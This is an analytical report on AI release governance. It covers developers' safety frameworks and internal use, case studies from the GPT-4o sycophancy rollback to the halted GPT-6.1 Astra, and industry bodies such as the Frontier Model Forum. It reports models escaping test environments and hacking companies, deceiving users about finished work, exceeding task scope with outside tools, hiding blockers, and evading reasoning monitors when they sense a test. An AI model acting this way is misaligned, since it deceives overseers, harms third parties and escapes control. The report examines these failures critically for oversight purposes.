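Both companies could easily improve their process by telling the board, before launch, whenever the chief executive wants to go ahead against the safety body's advice. This wouldn't slow down any release on which the chief executive and the safety body agreed. It would also produce a count of their disagreements, which can't be worked out from the current documents.

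Another weakness is the failure to specify how confident a safety body must be before it approves a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch newsletter, considers the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one but objects that its sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A cautious group could read this as one chance in a million and a relaxed one as one in a hundred, and giving either group a veto would not settle which level is required.

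### When a rival ships first

A developer that delays a dangerous model may achieve little if a competitor releases a similar one soon after. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow for this, in opposite ways. OpenAI sets a firm requirement and lists the conditions for relaxing it. Anthropic does not unconditionally promise to keep risk at an acceptable level, but makes stricter commitments for when its rivals are behind or behaving well.

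OpenAI's clause allows the company to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid "a race to the bottom", it must remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

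The last condition is weak. If a competitor released a hacking model with no safeguards, Larch's developer could drop its identity checks, keep some light monitoring, and still be the more careful of the two. The test of overall risk is also weak, because many small increases can add up. If ten decisions across the industry each raised the total risk by 5%, which each company considered too little to matter, together they would raise it by about 63%, since 1.05 to the tenth power is about 1.63.

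Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions outside this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, its evidence includes the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The group could therefore find Larch acceptable partly because a similar model was already on sale, and the clause's conditions would not obviously apply.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised more than the current one. If a model needed stronger safeguards, Anthropic had to put them in place or act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic now argues that such a promise can backfire, because if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models.

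In its place, Anthropic has made two commitments to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or that are part of a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
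- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall level of protection.

In the remaining case, where a careless competitor is level or ahead, Anthropic does not promise to delay, though it says it would strongly consider a pause. Commercial pressure would also be greatest in this case, so the commitments are firmest when Anthropic has little to lose by keeping them.

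Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one company out of five might do very little for public safety. But each of the five could make the same argument, relying on its own guess about what the other four were doing. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know which case applies.

Anthropic makes it harder to use a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead. If such a comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The company must also publish what it knows about its competitors and how this affected its assessment, subject to redactions. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement but no approval from anyone above the chief executive. A better rule would probably combine OpenAI's requirement to stay ahead of the rival with Anthropic's extra approvals.

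Google DeepMind faces the same difficulty. According to ConductAtlas, the company acknowledges that its security measures provide their full benefit only if most of the industry adopts them.

### Use inside the company before launch

A model can do damage before any customer can use it. Employees may give it access to the company's code, let it run experiments for days, or use it to help build its successor. They may have been using it in these ways for months before a release committee meets.

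Tests meant to protect the public can also endanger it, because testers often work with the safeguards off. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI's safeguards were "intentionally not enabled". Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions.

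OpenAI's frameworks only partly cover internal use. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to agents that OpenAI uses only in-house if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. A model with High hacking ability needs protection against misalignment (behaviour its makers did not intend) before employees use it on a large scale. For a model with High ability to speed up AI research, the main table of requirements lists only security controls, even though this ability would be the most useful one inside OpenAI. Another part of the framework does call for a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at that level. The newer governance framework is narrower and applies to internal models only "in some cases", in connection with models that might get around human oversight.

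OpenAI's rule for a Critical model is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard, so it partly controls how long the halt lasts. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but it labeled Astra Critical while still linking to the old version.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on disclosure. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, including any that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of recognising the danger. Outsiders would learn about the model unusually early by industry standards, but the company may already have used it heavily for a month. In each report, Anthropic must also reassess whether its decisions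 to use such models internally still seem reasonable. The company also reviews models before deploying them internally, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on that process.

Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use in September 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This is in principle the simplest of the three approaches, because a dangerous model needs the same kind of safety case before wide internal use as before it goes on sale. A small internal trial could still escape review, as could a model the company had not yet recognised as dangerous.

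Critics doubt that companies follow these documents in practice. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September 2026 that models inside the laboratories "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing", according to Gioino. Chan also suggested that published evaluations may not reflect how companies use their models. This is one expert's judgement rather than a count of untested models, but the summer's incidents make it hard to dismiss.

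OpenAI has since proposed checks earlier in development. In August it paused some training and said it would introduce safeguards sooner. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for them. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

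If there were checks at each of these stages, Larch would need approval before its training continued, before employees relied on it, and before its launch. Each approval would need someone with the authority to refuse. The first two would be harder to enforce from outside, because no customer is waiting for the model and people outside the company may not know it exists.

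## Case reports: checks that were skipped, overruled or obeyed

OpenAI and Anthropic have written down who approves a launch. It is harder to find out what those people do when a test goes badly a week before the launch date. Most of the evidence comes from leaks, resignations and companies' own explanations of what went wrong.

### A trial of Bing that skipped the safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review the most capable models before their first release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, on some users in India. The board had not reviewed the trial, in which some of the answers came from an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released.

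The trial became public in June 2024, when Kevin Roose of the New York Times published the account of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said the board had learned of the trial from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and had then done nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft first denied the story and said the trial had not used any OpenAI model. It soon confirmed that it had run small trials with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. It also said that a predecessor to the board had approved the public launch of the new Bing in early 2023.

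Kokotajlo was not a neutral witness. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that he left OpenAI after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. But Microsoft had strong reasons to keep denying the story, so its confirmation settles the main point. Kokotajlo is still the only source for the claim that the board stood by afterwards.

After the public launch in February 2023, the chatbot insulted some users and told Roose that it loved him. A review of the Indian trial might have revealed this behaviour months earlier.

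Microsoft may not have considered the trial a release. But if Larch's developer had ten million customers and gave the unapproved model to 1% of them to see whether they liked it, 100,000 people would have it. A company could prevent this by requiring approval before anyone outside the company uses a model.

A company can also decide that a model doesn't need a particular check. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, although it said the model beat some of its existing ones on certain tests, particularly in programming. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025), a spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". OpenAI may still have run safety tests, but outsiders got no separate report on them. Because OpenAI decided which of its models counted as frontier models, it also decided which launches outsiders could examine.

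### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it three days later (FXStreet, 2025).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not list flattery as a danger, so the Safety Advisory Group had no obvious role in the decision. OpenAI's published explanation does not name the person or committee that approved the launch.

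The update had gone through a lot of testing. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, describes four kinds of check and estimates that together they produced hundreds of signals:

- In offline evaluations, staff scored the model on fixed sets of questions, some public and some private.
- In spot checks, experts talked to the model and looked for odd behaviour.
- In safety evaluations, testers tried it on high-risk subjects.
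- In A/B tests, a small number of real users received the new version, and OpenAI measured how long they spent with it and how often they clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model, but some experts said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

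The A/B tests were particularly poor at catching this fault because of how OpenAI had trained the update. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been "holding sycophancy in check". A model that flatters users will do well both in training that rewards approval and in a test that measures it, so adding more users to the trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

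Other causes may have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who said the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects. OpenAI also found that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

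Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts who had talked to the model. The criticism is fair, but the experts' warning was vague. Some worried more about a change in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests. OpenAI staff had discussed the danger of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no pre-launch evaluation tracked it. Such an evaluation could have given the experts a score to support their concerns.

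The experts are also easy to trust in hindsight. Interconnects points out that odd models are common in AI development, and that testers can find it very hard to tell what is wrong with one, or whether anything is. Suppose five of every 100 updates have a serious fault of this kind, and experts feel uneasy about four of those five but also about 24 of the 95 harmless ones. Only four of their 28 warnings, or one in seven, would be correct.

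A one-in-seven chance of a serious fault easily justifies a few more days of testing, especially for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Cancelling an update at every such warning would discard six good updates for each bad one. OpenAI could have delayed the launch without scrapping the update, asked the uneasy experts for their worst examples, turned these into a test, and compared the new version with the old one.

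OpenAI changed its launch rules afterwards. It promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block one, even if it could measure them only roughly and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try new versions early.

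The new rules give expert testers a much better chance of being heard, but they don't settle how many testers must object or who decides if the testers disagree. A tester relying on them in a dispute over a launch would still have to persuade whoever was in charge.

Nearly all of this account comes from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose. Its admission that it launched despite the testers' doubts is believable because it made the company look worse. OpenAI also could hardly have hidden the fault, since users could see it in their own conversations. If the update had instead made GPT-4o slightly better at helping hackers, few users would have noticed, and OpenAI might not have published an explanation.

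### Meta hands reviews to product teams

For years, Meta's risk reviewers had to approve a new feature before it reached users of Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the conditions for launch. The team itself then confirms that it has met the conditions. It can ask for a human review, but doesn't need one by default.

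Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex problems, and that it audited the system's decisions. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Risk staff would still write much of the standard. Product teams would take over most of the testing and much of the blocking, since a team that wrongly confirmed it had met a condition could launch anyway. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He also said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

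There is a reasonable case for Meta's plan. Suppose reviewers have 1,000 hours a month for 1,000 features, or an hour each. If software safely clears 900 of them, the reviewers can spend ten hours on each of the other 100. Reviewing the dangerous features carefully is probably more useful than reviewing every feature quickly.

But this works only if the reviewers' hours aren't cut and the software picks the right 100 features. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Meta had laid off more than 100 people from its risk organisation, and the company again credited automation. If half the reviewers leave, the ten hours become five. The sorting also depends on questionnaires filled in by people who want to launch. A product manager who overlooked a danger when designing a feature may overlook it again when answering the questions, and so get an instant approval without lying.

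No published account links a particular harm to the new process, and the leaked documents described a plan rather than its results. Meta could test the process by having people review a random sample of automatically approved features, without telling them what the software had decided, and counting how often they disagreed with the software.

### Safety teams that companies closed

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off the remaining members, as Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer.

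The team could advise but not block a launch. It had warned that Bing Image Creator could harm artists by imitating their work, and it had suggested remedies. Team members told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the tool in some countries without adopting any of the remedies. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch because of the team's concerns. Readers cannot tell who was right without the list of remedies and a record of the changes.

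Platformer also obtained a recording of a meeting about the 2022 cuts. In it, a Microsoft vice-president described very high pressure from the top to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, and said the work was moving into the product teams. Microsoft similarly said in public that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI, which remained open.

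OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed it. The company told Bloomberg it was integrating the team's work more deeply across its research. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI disputed this criticism, according to Voss.

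Companies have explained other closures in much the same way:

| Team | Date | What the company or the team's leader said |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | March 2023 | More people in product teams and a central office now share the work |
| Meta, Responsible AI | November 2023 | Most members would move to the generative AI group |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | May 2024 | The work would continue across the research teams |
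| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Members would join other teams |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | February 2026 | The change was a routine reorganisation, and members moved to other teams |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | July 2026 | OpenAI denies having closed it |

The news site The Information reported that Meta had closed its team. Platformer reported that OpenAI had closed its Mission Alignment team, which had promoted the company's mission internally and externally. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team and later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, announced in a farewell post that his team was closing.

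These closures are limited evidence about release decisions. Superalignment did research on future systems and did not approve launches. AGI Readiness advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for very capable AI. Preparedness is the exception. Its staff ran tests that OpenAI's framework requires before a launch, so losing that team would directly affect a release.

"Spreading the work" can also be a good idea, since reviewers embedded in product teams hear about problems sooner. But closing a central team usually removes the separate budget and chain of command that the Columbia board wanted for safety staff. Reviewers who used to report to a head of ethics then report to a manager who has a launch date to meet.

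To judge whether the work survived, outsiders would need to know how many of the team's members were still doing it a year later, who set their pay, and whether anyone could still take an objection to someone above the product manager. Companies rarely publish any of this. Reporters have mostly learned about closures from departing employees, who know the old team well but can't see what happens after they leave.

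### GPT-6.1 Astra: a finding that stopped a launch

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Zeff (2026) first reported the decision in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, which attributed it to concerns that researchers had raised during internal tests.

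The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, and at writing. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse than its predecessor in two ways:

- It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done.
- It was worse at "scope authorization". It would push ahead with a task without asking the user, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

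For example, a user might ask such a model to tidy a company's customer records. The model might copy them to an outside service to work faster, fail to finish, and then report success. These faults are more dangerous together because the user needs an honest report to discover that the model has gone too far.

Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI did not say publicly who had made that judgment. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Jain but does not name the committee or executive who made the decision. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive would normally decide, but neither of Jain's findings clearly concerns any of the three abilities that framework covers. The findings fit better with OpenAI's promise, made after the GPT-4o episode, to treat deception and unreliability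 as grounds for blocking a launch. Jain's quoted remarks do not confirm that OpenAI was applying that rule.

Technical staff found a fault and the company acted on it, but the case doesn't show that the staff could have stopped the launch against the wishes of Sam Altman, the chief executive. Researchers who objected that week probably met little resistance. Altman was already calling for the industry to slow down, and a week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House.

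Outside experts welcomed the decision but wanted to know more about it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and a way to find out how companies make such decisions. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to withhold it. Baronchelli also said that people could not tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm.

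Beaumont says the launch was delayed, while Zeff says OpenAI scrapped it to work on safer future models. Later events fit Zeff's version better. On 26 October OpenAI published a safety report for a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, as an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its "new frontier model for your hardest projects".

The new model was not clearly more honest than the one OpenAI already sold. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, in which OpenAI reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) covers this fault in a section called "Blocker Deception". So OpenAI withheld one model partly because it was less honest than its predecessor about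 what it had done, and seven weeks later released another that did worse than its predecessor on a similar measure.

OpenAI may have had a good reason. The second lapse could have been much smaller than the first, or the model's better results elsewhere may have outweighed it. But OpenAI might also have lowered its standard as the pressure to release grew. If it had published a pass mark before the tests, outsiders could have told these explanations apart.

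A comparison with the previous model is also a weak standard if that model was bad. Mowshowitz, a prominent commentator on AI safety, considered GPT-6 Astra already "pretty misaligned". GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that a model that recognises a test can behave well during it, so scores may stay steady even as the model's behaviour outside tests gets worse. If so, even a company that always acts on its test results could gradually release less trustworthy models.

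### Smaller corrections before launch

Cancelling a model is the most drastic way to obey a check. In September, OpenAI took less drastic steps with GPT-6 Astra. It restricted access to the model's hacking abilities, trained it to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably, and added monitoring that could stop suspicious activity. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI said the protections on its public products would have prevented the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. That may be true, but only if OpenAI had also used those protections inside the company.

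A correction to GPT-6.2 Astra is easier to follow, because the outside tester published its own account. SecureBio is a nonprofit that works to prevent biological disasters. OpenAI gave it early access to the model, and SecureBio chose its own methods. It could report a problem but had no power to delay the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
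|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI launches the model |

In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get past the screening that companies making DNA to order use to detect dangerous sequences. The model can refuse such requests, and a separate OpenAI filter can block the exchange. With the filter switched off, earlier models had refused every request in this test, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all.

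Versions with full protection had blocked every request from the start, so ordinary users would probably not have got this help even without the correction. The model's own refusals still matter, because an attacker might find a way round the filter and OpenAI may switch it off for trusted customers. If SecureBio had tested only the finished product, it would have seen a perfect score and missed the fault. This is a good reason to give outside testers access to versions with some protections removed.

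In response to the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra, Barez warned that training a model to do better on the test where a problem appeared may leave the underlying problem in place. A perfect score on the same test after the correction therefore does not prove that the problem is fixed. To check, SecureBio or another tester would need to try requests that OpenAI had not seen.

The correction also took no more than a week, and SecureBio mentions no delay to the launch. A company can act on a finding like this much more easily than on one that would make it miss its October release, so the case provides little evidence of what OpenAI would do if an outside tester asked for another two months.

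### Failures leak, and refusals rarely do

Zeff calls the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. It is rare among publicly known cases, but companies have little reason to announce that they cancelled a model nobody was expecting. Bad launches are more likely to come to light because users complain and former employees sometimes explain what happened.

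Invented numbers show how misleading this could be. Suppose checks find serious faults in 100 models, and companies hold back 80 of them and launch the other 20 anyway. Ten of the launches go wrong and are reported in the press, but only four of the decisions to hold back a model are reported. Newspaper readers might then reasonably conclude that companies overrule their checks in ten cases out of 14, or 71% of the time, when the true figure would be 20%.

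Nobody knows the real proportions, so guessing can't correct for the bias. Companies can also push the bias the other way by publicising a refusal that makes them look responsible and staying silent about an override that nobody noticed. Outside testers who publish their findings reduce the bias a little. Without SecureBio's report, few people would have heard about the 2.1% refusal rate.

The same bias makes people who raise warnings look more reliable than they are. If a tester objects, the company launches anyway and nothing goes wrong, the objection goes unreported. The public heard about the testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update because it turned out badly, but doesn't hear about any testers who had similar doubts about an update that was fine.

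## The record of AI industry bodies

When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was too deceptive, its competitors were still free to release equally deceptive models. An industry body could in principle hold all of these companies to the same standard. So far, AI industry bodies have mostly written advice, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one that might do more.

### How rivals agree on a text

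An industry body usually develops a shared practice from its members' own methods. Members explain how they do something, such as testing a model for hacking abilities, and staff compare the methods and write a draft. The members ask for changes until they can accept the text, and the body publishes it. Each company then decides whether to change what it does.

The need for agreement among members tends to weaken an industry body's standards. Suppose six companies want to set a minimum period of red-teaming before a launch, and they currently spend one, two, four, four, six and eight weeks on it. If all six must agree, and none will accept a minimum longer than its current period, the minimum will be one week and no company will have to change anything.

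A majority vote could set a four-week minimum, because four of the six companies already meet it. But if membership is voluntary, the other two, whose testing most needs to improve, could ignore the rule or leave.

Staff can avoid this argument by describing several options and letting each company choose. Everybody can sign such a text, and a company new to the subject may learn a lot from it, but it won't stop anyone from launching after a week.

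### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies were still its only members in May 2026, so it includes most of the leading American developers but not xAI or any Chinese company.

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit and does not lobby. According to its *Our mission*, members' fees pay for its work and their representatives make up the board that oversees it. The Forum also helped set up a separate fund for outside research, which started with more than $10 million from its backers and partners, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI-backed AI safety forum names first director, plans advisory board* (2023).

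The founders originally planned to seek outside advice through an advisory board. In their launch statement, which appears in Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, they promised to establish it within months, with members from a range of backgrounds. A 2024 copy of Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* still included this promise, but the governance section of the current version no longer mentions the advisory board. The Forum does consult outside experts on particular subjects, but they have no seat on the Forum's board, so the companies can decide which advice to take.

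To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the forum's *Membership*. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, adds that members must commit money and time for at least three years and have a safety review process that can delay or suspend a deployment. The review requirement is useful because a company with no way of stopping a launch can't enforce any standard. But OpenAI could meet it even if its chief executive overruled every recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

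The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists five areas of work:

- biological risks
- cyber risks and the security of AI systems
- safety frameworks
- the science of AI safety
- sharing information between companies

Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 short issue briefs, five longer technical reports and one research update published by the end of July 2026. One of these 24 documents dates from 2023, seven from 2024, eight from 2025 and eight from the first seven months of 2026. The Forum had also sent five comments to US government agencies and testified to Congress once. Eight of the 18 briefs have "early", "emerging" or "preliminary" in the title. These words describe the science fairly, but they also make it easier for a company to treat the briefs as optional.

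### One brief, from negotiation to publication

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief on incident reporting grew out of a March 2025 agreement by all its members to tell each other about certain dangers. The Forum had spent the previous year working out the agreement's scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

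The agreement covers attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models, model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, and flaws such as jailbreaks. For example, if Larch's developer found a new way to get past the model's safeguards, it could warn the other members before criminals tried the same method on those members' models.

Staff then had to build a system for exchanging this information securely. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had used some of this material to write guidance on prompts that can serve both harmless and dangerous purposes.

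Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, which separates three activities that people often confuse. If a criminal used a jailbreak on Larch to attack a hospital, telling other developers about the jailbreak would be information sharing, notifying the authorities about the attack would be incident reporting, and blocking the criminal and fixing the safeguard would be incident response.

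Two days after publishing the brief, the Forum presented its recommendations at a workshop run by NIST, the US government's standards institute. In the slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum says it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. It therefore advises on how such a system should work without collecting the reports.

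It is much harder to establish whether members changed anything because of the brief. The Forum says information sharing has led to concrete safety improvements across its member firms, but it does not describe any. The Future of Life Institute judged in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that details of how companies were using the agreement were unclear. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers, but the Forum could still publish how many warnings its members exchanged and how many led to a fix.

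The Forum's work on pre-release testing also began with its members' experts and led to papers in July 2024, December 2024 and April 2025. In each case, outsiders can read the final text but cannot see how members negotiated it, so they don't know whether a member asked for something stricter and was refused.

### Methods without pass marks

In the brief on incident reporting, the Forum recommends tying the definition of a reportable incident to "concrete thresholds or harm categories", but proposes no threshold. It also recommends deadlines that allow for thorough analysis, without suggesting a number of days. If Larch helped a criminal steal $2 million from a bank, its developer could follow all of this advice and report the theft within three days, within three months or not at all.

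Several of the recommendations would also suit the Forum's members. The Forum wants companies that have to report incidents to help define what counts as one, and it doesn't want information shared between companies to trigger a duty to tell a regulator. There is a good argument for both. Engineers know which events are serious, and a company that could be fined for every admission would soon stop making them. But companies also benefit from narrow definitions and long deadlines, so officials should treat the brief as expert advice from an interested party.

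The Frontier Model Forum has been more specific elsewhere. Its information-sharing agreement lists nine permitted uses. For example, a member that receives a jailbreak from a rival may use it to test or protect its own models, but not to win customers. Security experts from the member companies have also written a shared method for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's protections against hacking. The Forum quotes Anthropic's head of public affairs calling the method "practical" and "evidence-based".

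A shared scale like this lets Google and OpenAI mean the same thing by a "severe" bypass, but it doesn't oblige either to delay a model that has one. The members seem to find it easier to agree on how to measure a danger than on when it should prevent a sale, as one would expect from companies that all want to keep control of their own launches.

The Frontier Model Forum does hope to go further. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists standardised evaluation protocols and reporting requirements among the Forum's aims. Its director, Meserole, can also point to some influence, saying in *Annual Letter from the Executive Director* that the Forum has played "a key role in pioneering" safety frameworks.

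The best defence of the Forum's caution is that the field is young and a bad standard would be hard to remove. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance partly because the best ones kept changing. But an industry body can publish a provisional threshold and set a date to review it. METR put an eight-hour hacking threshold in its template, and the Forum's six members have far more test results on which to base one.

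### Other kinds of body

Unlike most industry bodies, the Forum admits only large developers. Some other bodies give outsiders a vote, and some issue a grade or certificate instead of advice.

The Partnership on AI brings technology companies together with universities, charities and campaign groups, and its board has included corporate and non-profit members since it was founded in 2016. In October 2023 it published guidance on releasing foundation models, the large models that other products build on. The recommendations get stricter as models become more capable and more freely accessible. For the most capable models, the partnership favours a gradual release with restricted access before developers consider open release.

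Campaigners who join AI industry bodies probably widen the range of harms that the bodies' guidance covers, but they have little power over the member companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in 2020 because it had not seen its participation change how the member companies behaved.

**MLCommons** is an engineering consortium of companies and academics that builds benchmarks, mainly through working groups that try to reach consensus. In December 2024 it launched AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots that covers 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and dangerous weapons. The consortium keeps some test prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

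Most of the grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a reference system. If the reference system gives 40 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, a chatbot that gives fewer than 20 is "very good", one that gives between 20 and 60 is "good", and one that gives more than 120 is "poor". To be "excellent", a chatbot must give fewer than one unsafe answer in 1,000, whatever the reference system does. These rules are much more precise than anything in the Forum's brief, and they make it easy for a customer to compare two products. But MLCommons doesn't say which grade a chatbot needs before release, and a short exchange with a chatbot reveals little about whether a model could spend eight hours breaking into a network.

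**The Coalition for Health AI** covers only health care. Hospitals, universities and technology companies use it to write guidance and a standard "model card", which summarizes what a medical AI tool does and how its developer tested it. The narrow focus helps because hospitals in different states have similar concerns about software that reads scans.

The coalition has also found a possible route to enforcement. In September 2025 it issued voluntary guidance with the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Hospitals could hardly ignore the guidance if the commission later made it a condition of accreditation. The coalition's influence has worried some Republican members of Congress, who feared that its plan for a network of laboratories to test medical AI would give large companies in the coalition power over smaller competitors.

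ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. National standards bodies vote on it, with one vote per country. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the countries taking part in the work support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Companies influence the text by sending experts to their national committees, but they cannot vote internationally or veto the result.

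An accredited outside firm can certify that a company meets the standard, and withdraw the certificate if a later inspection finds serious failings. However, the standard mostly concerns process. A company must assess its risks, assign responsibilities and keep records, but it decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Larch's developer, which uses an eight-hour hacking threshold, and a rival with an 80-hour threshold could both be certified.

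Work on a more specialised standard has begun. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared developers' safety frameworks with international risk-management standards and found both similarities and differences. In June 2026, an American standards committee invited companies, officials, academics and campaigners to help write a framework specifically for frontier AI (ANSI, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). This process is more open than the Forum's, but hundreds of people may debate the text, so it could take years, and the models will change in the meantime.

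| Body | Who decides | What it produces | What happens to a company that ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Representatives of six developers | Briefs, reports and shared warnings | No known penalty |
| Partnership on AI | A board from companies and non-profits | Guidance | No known penalty |
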